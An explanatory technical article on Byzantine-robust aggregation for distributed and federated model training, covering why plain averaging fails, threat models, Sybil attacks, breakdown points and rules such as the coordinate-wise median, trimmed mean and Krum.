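# Robust aggregation and trustworthy consensus: training a shared model when some participants are malicious or unreliable

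## Why averaging fails when some participants lie or break

Robust aggregation is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send wrong results. Most systems average the computers' contributions, which lets a single bad contributor control the outcome. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule under which a limited number of bad contributors can move the result only so far. Systems without a central computer also face the problem of consensus, which requires the honest machines to end up with the same model even though some of the machines they exchange messages with may send false information.

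### Training one model on many machines

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. Write $\theta$ for the list of parameters and $L(\theta)$ for the average loss. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way:

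$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\, \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size, or learning rate. On a large dataset the exact gradient costs too much, so each step uses a small random batch of examples and makes do with an estimate. This variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), is the core of most modern training.

The commonest way to spread the work over $n$ machines puts a server in the middle. In the version that Pinot and Gupta (2023) set out in *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning*, the server sends the current parameters to every worker. Worker $i$ computes a gradient estimate $g_i$ on its own data and sends it back, and the server averages the estimates and takes a step:

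$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i .$$

Averaging helps because each worker's estimate is noisy and the errors of different workers partly cancel. For well-behaved loss functions and workers with the same data, the error remaining after $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/(nT)$, so doubling the number of workers helps about as much as doubling the number of rounds. A rule that discards some updates tends to lose part of this benefit, which is one reason system builders are slow to abandon the mean.

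Federated learning applies the same idea to data that cannot move. Phones, hospitals or companies train a shared model on their own records and send out only the resulting updates. Participants often take many gradient steps before they report, so they may send a change in parameters instead of a single gradient. The distinction does not matter for most of what follows, and "update" here means the vector a participant sends in a round.

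The other arrangement has no server. Each node keeps its own copy of the parameters, takes a gradient step on its own data, sends the result to its neighbours, and then replaces its copy with an average of its own and its neighbours' copies. As this averaging (known as gossip) repeats, information from distant nodes arrives through the nodes in between, and the copies draw together. No single machine can bring the system down by crashing, but no machine sees every update, and a misbehaving node can send different values to different neighbours. Since every node does its own averaging, any weakness in the average affects every node.

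Real systems can mix the two designs. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that volunteers trained over the ordinary internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. Each participant posts its updates to online storage, then downloads the others' updates and averages them itself. But a validator first scores the updates and picks which ones count in each round, so it still does part of the server's job.

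### Participants that break and participants that lie

A participant is Byzantine if it may send anything. In the standard notation, up to $f$ of the $n$ participants may be Byzantine, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Pinot and Gupta list software bugs, hardware errors, poisoned or irrelevant data, and break-ins as ordinary causes. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2023), a primer from the Swiss university EPFL, likewise counts both nodes with corrupt data and machines that misbehave outright as Byzantine.

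The word "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals must reach a common decision, such as whether to attack or retreat, although some of them are traitors who may tell different colleagues different things. Lamport later explained that he wanted a story because he had seen how much attention the dining philosophers problem gained from having one. He first made the generals Albanian, thinking few Albanians would be in a position to object. His colleague Jack Goldberg pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania, so Lamport made the generals Byzantine instead.

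Much of the evidence that some participants send wrong values comes from data centres where nobody is trying to cheat. Chips sometimes compute a wrong answer without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older kind of random bit-flip. If the corrupted number stays within a plausible range, the cluster exchanges it as a true value, and training appears to progress without improving the model. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) collects reports from companies that train the largest models, including Google, which had such disruptions every one to two weeks while training its Gemini models, and Meta, which counted six in a 54-day run.

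ByteDance's experience suggests that operators can find and remove only some bad chips beforehand. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) from the company's production clusters. Standard stress tests miss more than 60 percent of such devices. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in testing before deployment, and 40 percent surfaced about a year into service. A defective chip can pass a test because it may fail only on some inputs on some days. In one case, engineers restarted the same job ten times from the same saved state. The loss jumped in six of the runs, at varying steps, and stayed normal in the others.

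Open participation also makes malice possible, because the operator knows very little about who is contributing. Anyone with at least eight high-end GPUs could join the Covenant run. *Agora* (2026) reports a 40-day run, also open to anyone, in which 330 contributors trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model mostly on consumer GPUs.

For their proofs, researchers usually assume something harsher than ordinary lying or breakdown. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the Byzantine workers know the server's combining rule, see every other worker's update, and coordinate with one another. Few real attackers can do all of this, and a worn-out chip can do none of it. A guarantee proved under this assumption also covers the milder cases, but a rule built for the worst case may be more cautious than a data centre needs.

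### One bad update controls the average

Blanchard and colleagues start from a negative result that rules out the average and every close relative of it. Suppose the server combines the updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$ by a fixed weighted sum,

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i ,$$

in which no weight $\lambda_i$ is zero. The plain average is the case where every weight equals $1/n$. Let participant $n$ be Byzantine, and let $U$ be any vector whatever. Participant $n$ sends

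$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Big).$$

When the server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$ and adds the other terms, the honest contributions cancel and $F = U$. One participant can therefore choose the exact output in every round and keep training from converging.

Suppose ten participants are training a model with one parameter. Nine honest participants each send 1, so the average should be 1. The tenth sends $-19$, which makes the sum $9 - 19 = -10$ and the average $-1$. The model takes a step of the right length in the wrong direction, and the loss goes up.

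Adding more honest participants does not help much. If 999 of them send 1, the last participant can get the same result by sending $-1999$, which the rule allows. The attack also works without seeing what the others sent. The attacker then cannot hit a chosen target exactly, but a large enough vector will outweigh the honest sum whatever it is.

Blanchard and colleagues point out why changing the weights fails. The server could cancel the damage by setting $\lambda_n$ to zero, but it would have to know which participant is Byzantine.

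Many training systems already clip gradients, meaning that they shrink any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold. Whether this protects against a corrupted gradient depends on where the clipping happens. In the example above, the corrupted average of $-1$ has the same length as the honest average of 1, so limiting the length of the average does not correct it. Altenbernd and colleagues describe another failure. If one machine's faulty gradient is so large that the length of the combined gradient becomes infinite, the clipping formula divides by infinity and sets the whole gradient to zero, which discards that round's work from every machine, possibly thousands of them. They worked this out from the formula and from experiments on a single GPU, and did not test it on a cluster.

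Clipping each update before averaging works better. The Covenant run did something similar, scaling participants' contributions relative to their median size so that none could dominate. In the ten-participant example, a rule that cut $-19$ down to the median size of 1 would leave an average of 0.8, which still points in the right direction. But the protection weakens as the number of bad participants grows. If four of the ten send $-1$, the average falls to 0.2, and no update is large enough to be clipped. The theorem does not apply to such a rule only because the rule is not linear, as the factor applied to each update depends on the updates themselves.

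Classical fault-tolerant computing instead has all the machines perform the same steps and compare results. Blanchard and colleagues considered two forms of this approach for SGD and rejected both. The machines could agree on a batch of data and all compute the update from it, but then each would repeat the whole computation, so there would be no point in distributing it. Or the machines could agree on which proposed update to apply, but they couldn't check that it came from real data. Blanchard and colleagues therefore propose a different rule for combining updates, a nonlinear one called Krum, which selects a single update close to most of the others.

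### The loss of the honest participants

Before anyone can judge a replacement rule, the goal of training needs restating. Ordinarily it is to minimise the average loss over all participants, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L_i(\theta)$, where $L_i$ is the loss on participant $i$'s data. With Byzantine participants this stops making sense, because a machine that can send anything need not have any data behind what it sends. Recent work therefore counts only the honest participants, as Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) do in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of honest participants, $n - f$ of them. The goal is to minimise

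$$L_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} L_i(\theta).$$

With $f = 0$ this is the usual objective again.

The system's operators cannot compute $L_{\mathcal{H}}$, because nobody knows $\mathcal{H}$. In each round, an aggregation rule can instead estimate the honest average, which is the mean of the updates that the honest participants sent. In the example, the honest average is 1, and the plain mean differs from it by 2.

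Finding the true minimum of a neural network's loss is computationally intractable in general, so the usual standard is weaker. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call an algorithm $(f, \varepsilon)$-Byzantine resilient if, despite $f$ Byzantine workers, it outputs parameters $\hat\theta$ with $\|\nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat\theta)\|^2 \le \varepsilon$. This means the honest loss is nearly flat at $\hat\theta$, so no small step would improve it much. A smaller $\varepsilon$ is a stronger guarantee.

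### Why honest updates differ

If all honest participants sent exactly the same vector, the server could take whichever vector the majority sent. Pinot and Gupta give this solution for workers that hold identical data and compute exact gradients. Honest updates usually differ, however, because participants hold different data and estimate their gradients from samples, so a false update can be hard to tell from an honest one.

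The first is noise. An honest participant estimates its gradient on a random batch, and a different batch would have given a different estimate. The standard assumption is that the estimate $g_i$ is right on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[g_i] = \nabla L_i(\theta)$, and that its expected squared error has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|g_i - \nabla L_i(\theta)\big\|^2 \le \sigma^2 .$$

A participant can reduce noise by computing on more examples. The average over a batch of 16 independent examples has one sixteenth of the variance of a single example.

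The second is data difference. Two hospitals with different patients have different losses, and their true gradients would disagree even if each computed them over every record it holds. The usual measure is the average squared distance between the honest participants' true gradients and their common mean:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} \big\|\nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\big\|^2 \le G^2 \quad \text{for every } \theta .$$

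Larger batches do nothing to shrink $G^2$. It is a fact about who holds which data.

Suppose three of the nine honest participants have a true gradient of 0, three have 1 and three have 2. The honest average is 1, and $G^2$ is $2/3$. A tenth participant, which is Byzantine, also sends 0. The server cannot distinguish this value from the three honest zeros by looking at the numbers. If it discards all four zeros, the remaining values average 1.5, which is further from the honest average than the 0.9 it would get by keeping all ten. Allouah and colleagues make the general point that a server can confuse a Byzantine worker's gradient with a correct one from an honest worker who holds unusual data.

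Because the noise averages to zero, the cross terms drop out, and the expected spread of the honest updates around their own mean is at most $\sigma^2 + G^2$. A Byzantine participant has to stay roughly within this spread, since an update well beyond it is comparatively easy to discount. Ruan and colleagues prove that robust versions of plain SGD stall at an error with one term proportional to $\sigma^2$ and another proportional to $G^2$, however many rounds they run.

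The definition of $G$ has a flaw that matters for reading the guarantees. It requires one limit to hold at every possible $\theta$, and Ruan and colleagues note that this fails even for ordinary least-squares regression. Take two honest participants with losses $\theta^2$ and $3\theta^2$. Their gradients are $2\theta$ and $6\theta$, the mean is $4\theta$, and each lies $2\theta$ away from it, a distance that grows without end as $\theta$ does. Yet the two participants agree completely about the best answer, which is $\theta = 0$. The more general assumption, which Ruan and colleagues adopt, allows the disagreement to grow with the gradient itself:

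$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} \big\|\nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\big\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\big\|\nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\big\|^2 .$$

In the two-participant case this holds with $G = 0$ and $B^2 = 1/4$. Roughly, $G$ measures how much honest participants disagree about where the best parameters lie, and $B$ measures how much their losses differ in steepness. Most older guarantees assume $B = 0$, so they do not cover even this simple case.

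## Stating who may misbehave, and the limits that follow

Any guarantee for robust training assumes that at most $f$ participants misbehave, and only in certain ways. This assumption is called the threat model, or threat statement. The same aggregation rule can protect one system and fail in another because the assumption holds only in the first. Some threats also impose limits that no rule can overcome.

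### How many participants, and for how long

$f$ is an assumption, and nothing in the training run measures it. Many rules take it as an input because they discard a set number of updates or ignore the most distant ones. If the operator sets $f$ too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the rule discards honest information. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, point out that a server cannot in general tell a run with exactly $f$ Byzantine participants from one with fewer. An operator who sets $f = 3$ may therefore lose accuracy even when every participant is honest.

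It also matters whether the same participants stay Byzantine throughout. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) fixes the set for the whole run, as most research does. Defences that use a participant's past updates depend on this, because a good record means little if a different machine misbehaves each day. The defective chips that ByteDance found, which fail only on some inputs and some days, are closer to the case where the set changes. A cautious operator counts any participant that misbehaves even once as Byzantine. That keeps the proofs valid but can make $f$ much too large. For example, twelve machines that each fail in one separate round give $f = 12$, though no round contains more than one bad update.

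### What they know and what they can send

Like Blanchard and colleagues, Karimireddy and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the Byzantine workers collude and know what every other worker is doing. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, assume that attackers know less. In their setting, each participant receives the new model every round and can work out the total of the others' updates from the change, but not any individual honest update. This matters because an attacker who wants to stay within the spread of honest updates has to know roughly how wide it is. Collusion matters because several similar strange updates can pass for a group of honest participants with unusual data, while a single one is an outlier.

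A participant may also corrupt only its data. A hospital that runs the agreed software on mislabelled scans computes its gradient correctly but for the wrong loss, and the gradient is usually of ordinary size. A participant that controls its messages can send any vector. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that sophisticated poisoning strategies do more damage than data poisoning, even against robust defences. An operator can assume that only data will be corrupted if it controls the software that computes and sends the updates. Otherwise it is safer, and usual, to assume nothing about how faulty participants behave. Liu (2021) defends this choice in *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning*, arguing that the trusted parts of a system often cannot predict what the faulty ones will do.

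The threat statement should also cover who receives each update. With a server, each update has one recipient, and the server sends everyone the same model. Without one, a Byzantine node can send different values to different neighbours, so that honest nodes work from conflicting information. Liu and colleagues note that nodes can still imitate a server if every node has a link to every other and $f < n/3$. They do this through Byzantine broadcast, in which nodes exchange messages until all the honest ones hold the same version of what each sender sent. The threat statement should cover the server too, because a dishonest one could ignore the aggregation rule. Liu and colleagues assume that the server is trustworthy, and Fung and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised it.

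### One party with many identities

All of these assumptions concern the number of participants, but a server can count only identities. In a Sybil attack, one party registers and controls many identities. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), another survey, describes systems that let participants join and leave freely as inherently open to these attacks.

Fung and colleagues measured the damage on a small handwritten-digit recognition problem. Ten honest participants each held the images of a single digit, and the server averaged their updates over 3,000 rounds. The attacker's identities held images of the digit 1 labelled as 7. With one attacker identity, the final model classified 35.9 percent of 1s as 7s. With two, it classified 96.2 percent as 7s, while accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2 to 88.8 percent.

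The attacker controlled only two of the twelve identities. The attack worked because only one honest participant held any 1s, so the attacker outnumbered the honest side two to one on that digit. A low overall share of bad participants therefore gives little assurance of safety when the honest ones hold different data. The experiment used the plain average, so it does not show how a robust rule would have performed, but it does show that overall accuracy can hide the harm. Karimireddy and colleagues limit their work to the model's overall accuracy and describe targeted attacks of this kind as an open problem.

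An attacker can also defeat robust rules by registering many accounts, without better computers or cleverer updates. If thirty honest people join an open training run and one attacker registers thirty accounts, half of all identities are Byzantine. Weighting participants by how much data they hold does not help, since an attacker can inflate that amount by copying its dataset. Fung and colleagues assume that an attacker can get past account checks and create identities at will, and they conclude that it is then unrealistic to count on any fixed proportion of honest participants.

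*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* lists two countermeasures, managing identities and limiting how many new participants may join per round. A limit on joining slows an attacker down, but a patient one can still build up a majority. The threat statement should therefore start with the number of parties that may be dishonest and use it to calculate how many identities they could control. If two parties may be dishonest and each can hold up to five identities, then $f$ is 10.

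### Why half is the ceiling

Suppose ten participants are training a model and five may be Byzantine, so $n = 2f$. Five send 1 and the other five send $-1$. The right answer is 1 if the first five are honest and $-1$ if the other five are. The aggregation rule receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must return the same output, which is off by at least 1 in one of them. The dishonest half can make this worst-case error arbitrarily large by sending a more extreme number, such as $-1000$ instead of $-1$.

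Liu and colleagues turn this into a proof with two participants, one of them Byzantine. Suppose an algorithm guarantees an output within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the honest participant's best parameters. The Byzantine participant acts as an honest one would if its best parameters lay slightly more than $2\varepsilon$ away. Either participant could be the honest one, and no single output is within $\varepsilon$ of both points, so the guarantee fails in one of the two cases. The argument works for every $\varepsilon$ and extends to any $n$ with $f \ge n/2$. The proof covers deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. Choosing between the two points by coin toss would not restore the guarantee, because the choice would be wrong half the time.

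The Byzantine participants need few powers for this. They must agree on a false answer, but they do not have to see anyone's updates or send different values to different receivers, and they could use consistently corrupted data instead of sending false messages. The attack works even when the honest participants agree perfectly, with no noise and no differences in their data, so neither larger batches nor more similar data can raise the ceiling. Only information from outside the updates can do that, such as a trust observation, which is a separate signal about whether a given participant is honest. Ruan and colleagues exclude from their analysis methods that score updates against clean data held by the server, because such data is often unavailable.

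### The error that data difference makes unavoidable

When honest participants hold different data, even a small Byzantine minority causes an error that no algorithm can remove, because the server cannot distinguish a false update from an honest one based on unusual data. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations that produce the same messages. In an example with eight participants, $f = 2$, $G = 1$ and a single model parameter $\theta$, six participants have the loss $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0. The other two report gradients from the loss $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2 - 2\theta$, which is lowest at 2. If all eight are honest, the average loss is lowest at $\theta = 0.5$. If the last two are Byzantine and invented their loss, the honest loss is lowest at 0. Both cases respect the limit on data difference, since the spread of the honest gradients is 0.75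 in the first and 0 in the second.

An algorithm has to give one output for both. The best compromise is 0.25, where the honest gradient has size 0.25 whichever case is true, and its square is 0.0625. For general $n$, $f$ and $G$, the same construction gives

$$\max\ \|\nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(\hat\theta)\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n}\,G^2 ,$$

where the maximum is over the two cases. The bound holds however many rounds the participants run and however many gradients they compute. In the case where all eight are honest, any error comes purely from the need to guard against dishonesty that did not occur. The Byzantine participants in the other case behave exactly like honest ones with odd data, so a threat statement that allows only corrupted data and no false messages does not escape the bound.

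The bound is also close to the best possible. Allouah and colleagues proved in *Fixing by Mixing* that a suitable aggregation rule reduces the error to the same order, $(f/n)G^2$, whenever fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine.

Liu's survey describes the same loss in terms of whose data counts. For convex losses with a single parameter, Su and Vaidya proved that no algorithm can always minimise the plain average of the honest losses. An algorithm can instead minimise a weighted average, but it can guarantee weights bounded away from zero for only $|\mathcal{H}| - f$ of the honest participants. With ten participants, three of them Byzantine, the guarantee covers four of the seven honest ones. The other three may have almost no weight, and the survey's result does not determine which ones.

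Liu and colleagues work out when the honest participants' data overlaps enough to avoid the problem. Suppose that, for any $n - f$ participants and any $n - 2f$ of those, the best parameters for the smaller group lie within $\varepsilon$ of the best parameters for the larger one. Then some algorithm can come within $2\varepsilon$ of the honest optimum. If this condition fails, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a distance of $\varepsilon$. An operator who hands out the data can create this overlap by giving several participants the same examples, but hospitals that may not share records can't do this. If the model is large enough to fit every honest participant's data at once, all the honest gradients vanish at the same point and $G$ is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues prove convergence to an exact solution in this case if the Byzantine share is small enough compared with $1/B^2$.

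### A lower ceiling when honest losses differ in steepness

Differences in steepness between honest losses, which the factor $B$ measures, have a cost of their own. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that under the condition that includes $B$ the breakdown point, the Byzantine share beyond which no guarantee is possible, is not one half but

$$\frac{f}{n} = \frac{1}{2 + B^2}.$$

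The proof recreates the five-against-five tie with fewer Byzantine participants. With nine participants and $f = 3$, three have a steep loss whose minimum is at a distant point $z$, three have an equally steep loss with its minimum at 0, and three have an almost flat loss, also lowest at 0. Either steep group could be the Byzantine one. The participants with flat losses are honest in both cases, but their gradients are so small that they barely affect where the honest minimum lies. That minimum is close to $z$ if the steep group at 0 is Byzantine, and exactly 0 if the group at $z$ is. The steep groups are in effect tied three against three, and the server cannot tell which is honest.

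The example counts only if the honest participants satisfy the condition on data difference. Far from the minimum, $f$ of the $n - f$ honest participants have some gradient $g$, and the other $n - 2f$ have a gradient of nearly zero. Their mean is $\frac{f}{n-f}\,g$. A short calculation gives the spread around that mean as $\frac{n-2f}{f}$ times the squared length of the mean. The condition permits this for gradients of any size if

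$$B^2 \ge \frac{n - 2f}{f}, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad \frac{f}{n} \ge \frac{1}{2 + B^2}.$$

Near the honest minimum the mean gradient vanishes, so $G^2$ has to cover the remaining difference between the honest gradients. That difference stays small if the flat losses are made flatter as $z$ moves away. The attacker can therefore place $z$ as far away as it likes, and the error has no limit. In the example with nine participants, $(9-6)/3 = 1$, so three Byzantine participants are enough to cause this when $B^2 = 1$.

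Below the breakdown point, the same construction gives a lower limit on the squared honest gradient, $\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$. For twelve participants the numbers are:

| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Largest $f$ among 12 | Unavoidable error with $f = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 5 | $G^2/16$ |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3 | $G^2/12$ |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | $G^2/8$ |

Allouah and colleagues also tested four well-known aggregation rules on handwritten digits, with ten honest participants, each holding examples of a single digit, and one to nine Byzantine participants. All four rules failed once the Byzantine share passed one quarter, although the older theory allowed shares up to one half. This agrees with the new theorem, but the test used one simple model and one kind of attack, and all four rules shared a preprocessing step, so it could not show that every other rule would fail at the same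 point.

Applying the formula to a real system is harder because the operator isn't given $B$. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues prove that the condition always holds with $B^2 = 2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of any honest participant's loss and $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the average honest loss. If $L_{\max}$ is five times $\mu$, then $B^2$ is 9 and the guarantee stops at one participant in eleven. This value of $B$ is safe but may be far too pessimistic, and they had to estimate tighter ones with a heuristic. Karimireddy and colleagues also note that, over a limited range of parameters, one can choose a smaller $B$ by accepting a larger $G$. An operator can therefore claim to tolerate more Byzantine participants by accepting a larger error, so neither the tolerance nor the error is very informative without the other.

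The one-third limit at $B^2 = 1$ and the one-third limit in classical agreement theory have different causes. The classical limit applies when there is no trusted server and a Byzantine node can send different messages to different nodes, so a trusted server removes it. The limit found by Allouah and colleagues arises because honest participants' losses differ in steepness, and it holds even when a trusted server receives one clear message from every participant.

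### A threat statement for twelve hospitals

Suppose twelve hospitals want to train a model that finds fractures on X-rays, and a university runs the server. Their threat statement could read as follows.

Each hospital has signed a contract and holds one account, so no party can register twice. All updates count equally, however many X-rays a hospital reports. Up to two hospitals may be Byzantine, and a hospital that misbehaves in any round counts as Byzantine for the whole run. Byzantine hospitals may work together, know every other hospital's updates, and corrupt both their labels and their messages. The university is honest, receives one update from each hospital per round, and sends every hospital the same model. A pilot run suggests that the honest hospitals' data satisfies the condition on data difference with $B^2 = 1$ and a known $G$. Harm means a higher average loss for the honest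 hospitals, or a higher error rate on any one type of fracture.

The last clause is there because an average would hide attacks like the one on the digit 1. No theorem described so far covers that clause, so the hospitals would have to test for it separately.

With these figures, two Byzantine hospitals out of twelve are below the breakdown point of one third, and the unavoidable error is at least $G^2/12$. The margin is fairly comfortable, since $B^2$ would have to reach 4 before two hospitals could break the system. If the hospitals exchanged updates directly over a fully connected network, without the university, Byzantine broadcast would still tolerate two Byzantine hospitals, because they make up less than a third of the twelve.

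Suppose four of the hospitals use the same vendor's labelling software. One bug could corrupt the labels of all four, making them Byzantine even though nobody has cheated or holds a second account. Then $f = 4$, which puts the group exactly at the breakdown point, where no guarantee is possible. The hospitals can limit their claim to faults that affect at most two of them, or have someone check a sample of the vendor's labels before training starts.

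## Choosing the rule that combines the updates

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) points out that an aggregation rule needs more than resistance to Byzantine participants. A server that always returns zero is immune to them but useless. A usable rule has to keep most of the benefit of averaging while limiting how far a few updates can move the result.

One small example can illustrate nearly all the rules. Seven participants train a model with a single parameter, and up to two of them may be Byzantine, so $n = 7$ and $f = 2$. The five honest participants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.04. The two Byzantine ones send 5 and 6, which raises the mean of all seven to 2.31.

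### Rules that treat each parameter separately

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the $n$ values it has received for each parameter and keeps the middle one, or the average of the two middle ones if $n$ is even. In the example, the median is the fourth of the seven sorted values, 1.1. If $f < n/2$, the median always lies within the range of the honest values, because an honest majority guarantees at least one honest value at or below the middle and one at or above it. Byzantine participants can still push the median towards one end of that range.

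Sorting takes about $n \log n$ steps per parameter, so total computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters, $d$. The server can also split the model among several machines, each of which processes its slice independently.

The median's typical failure can occur even when every participant is honest. Suppose three participants send the updates $(3,0,0)$, $(0,3,0)$ and $(0,0,3)$, because each one's data affects a different parameter. Their average is $(1,1,1)$, but the median for each parameter is 0, so the model does not change.

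The coordinate-wise trimmed mean averages more of the values than the median does. For each parameter, the server drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the remaining $n - 2f$. In the example, it drops 0.9, 1.0, 5 and 6 and averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which gives 1.1. It needs $n > 2f$ and takes about as much computation as the median. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) gives a short proof that any Byzantine value that survives the trimming lies between the smallest and largest honest values. A Byzantine value larger than every honest value is one of at most $f$ such values, so the server drops it with the largest ones. The same reasoning applies to Byzantine values smaller than every honest value.

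With the trimmed mean, the server drops $2f$ values per parameter even if everyone is honest, which in the example is four out of seven. Some of these may be useful values. If only one hospital sees a certain rare fracture, its gradient may be the extreme one in the parameters that recognise that fracture, and the trimmed mean would remove those values every round.

Yin and colleagues worked out what the two rules cost in accuracy when every participant holds $k$ examples from the same source and a share $\alpha$ of the participants is Byzantine. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere like a bowl, no method can push the error below the order of

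$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\Big(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Big).$$

The trimmed mean reaches this order. The median has an extra error of order $1/k$, because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. The proof for the median also assumes a limit on how lopsided the gradients are. For twelve hospitals with 10,000 X-rays each, the extra error is about 0.0001, which is small compared with the ordinary sampling error $1/\sqrt{kn}$ of about 0.003. For 10,000 phones with 100 examples each, the extra error is 0.01 and the sampling error is 0.001. These figures leave out constant factors, but they suggest that the median works better with a few participants who have much data than with many who have little.

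### Rules that compare whole updates

The geometric median treats each update as a point in space and returns the point whose total distance to all of them is smallest:

$$\mathrm{GM}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \arg\min_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|y - x_i\| .$$

The geometric median minimizes the sum of its distances to the updates. Minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the plain mean. Because the distances are not squared, every update pulls on the result with the same strength however far away it is, so a participant gains nothing by sending 6,000 instead of 6. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which is 1.1 in the example. It also needs only $f < n/2$. In higher dimensions it has no formula, so the server approximates it by repeated weighted averaging, which takes about $nd$ operations per repetition.

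The geometric median can be far from the honest average when the honest updates fall into two groups. Suppose 50 honest participants send $-1$, another 50 send $+1$, and a single Byzantine one sends $+1$. The honest average is 0, but the geometric median and the ordinary median are both $+1$. The trimmed mean with $f = 1$ drops one value at each end and returns $1/99$, which is very close to the honest average.

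Krum returns one of the updates it received. Blanchard and colleagues showed that choosing the update closest to all the others fails as soon as two Byzantine participants cooperate: one sends an update from very far away, which shifts the centre of the whole set, and the other places its update near the shifted centre and is selected. Examining every group of $n - f$ updates and keeping the tightest resists such attacks, but with $n = 100$ and $f = 10$ there are about 17 trillion groups.

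Krum compares each update only with its nearest neighbours, so distant ones have no influence. The score of participant $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|x_i - x_j\|^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $x_i$, and the server returns the update with the lowest score. With $n = 7$ and $f = 2$, each score adds up three squared distances. Each of the two participants that sent 1.0 has neighbours at distances 0, 0.1 and 0.1, so their score is 0.02. The value 1.1 scores 0.03, 0.9 scores 0.06, 1.2 scores 0.09, and the values 5 and 6 score more than 30. Krum returns 1.0.

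Krum's guarantee requires $n \ge 2f + 3$. Up to $f$ of the $n - f - 2$ neighbours used in a score may be Byzantine, and the condition ensures that at least one is honest. A server can still compute Krum with fewer participants. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports that Krum worked well in tests with four participants and $f = 1$, but warns that being able to compute the rule does not make it resilient, since the theorem needs five participants for $f = 1$.

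Computing all the distances takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations, which is manageable for seven participants but slow for thousands. The larger drawback is that Krum uses one update and discards the rest, so that update's noise enters the model in full. The theorem by Blanchard and colleagues assumes that honest participants draw on the same data. It guarantees that Krum's output points on average roughly along the true gradient only if the noise, multiplied by a factor that depends on $n$ and $f$, is smaller than the gradient. For $n = 7$ and $f = 2$ the factor is about 7.3, so the noise must be less than about 14 percent of the gradient's length. Halving the noise takes batches four times as large. As training nears a minimum and the gradient shrinks, the noise from any fixed batch size eventually becomes too large to meet this condition.

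Multi-Krum ranks the updates by the same score and averages the $m$ best ones. With $m = 1$ it is Krum, and with $m = n$ it is the plain mean. In the example, $m = n - f = 5$ selects the five honest values and returns 1.04. *Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2019) uses $m = n - f - 2$, which is 3 here and gives 1.03. The paper shows that when no participant is Byzantine, Multi-Krum learns at about $m/n$ of the speed of plain averaging. A data centre with 100 workers and $f = 1$ would have $m = 97$ and keep about 97 percent of that speed, while Krum would use only one of the 100 updates.

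A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the Krum paper in 2017, objected that setting $m = n - f$ requires knowing how many participants are Byzantine. The objection also applies to Krum's score and to the trimmed mean. The outputs of Krum and Multi-Krum are also discontinuous, which *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) counts among the obstacles to running them without a server. When two updates have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in one of them can switch which is selected, so two machines with almost identical copies of the updates may return quite different vectors.

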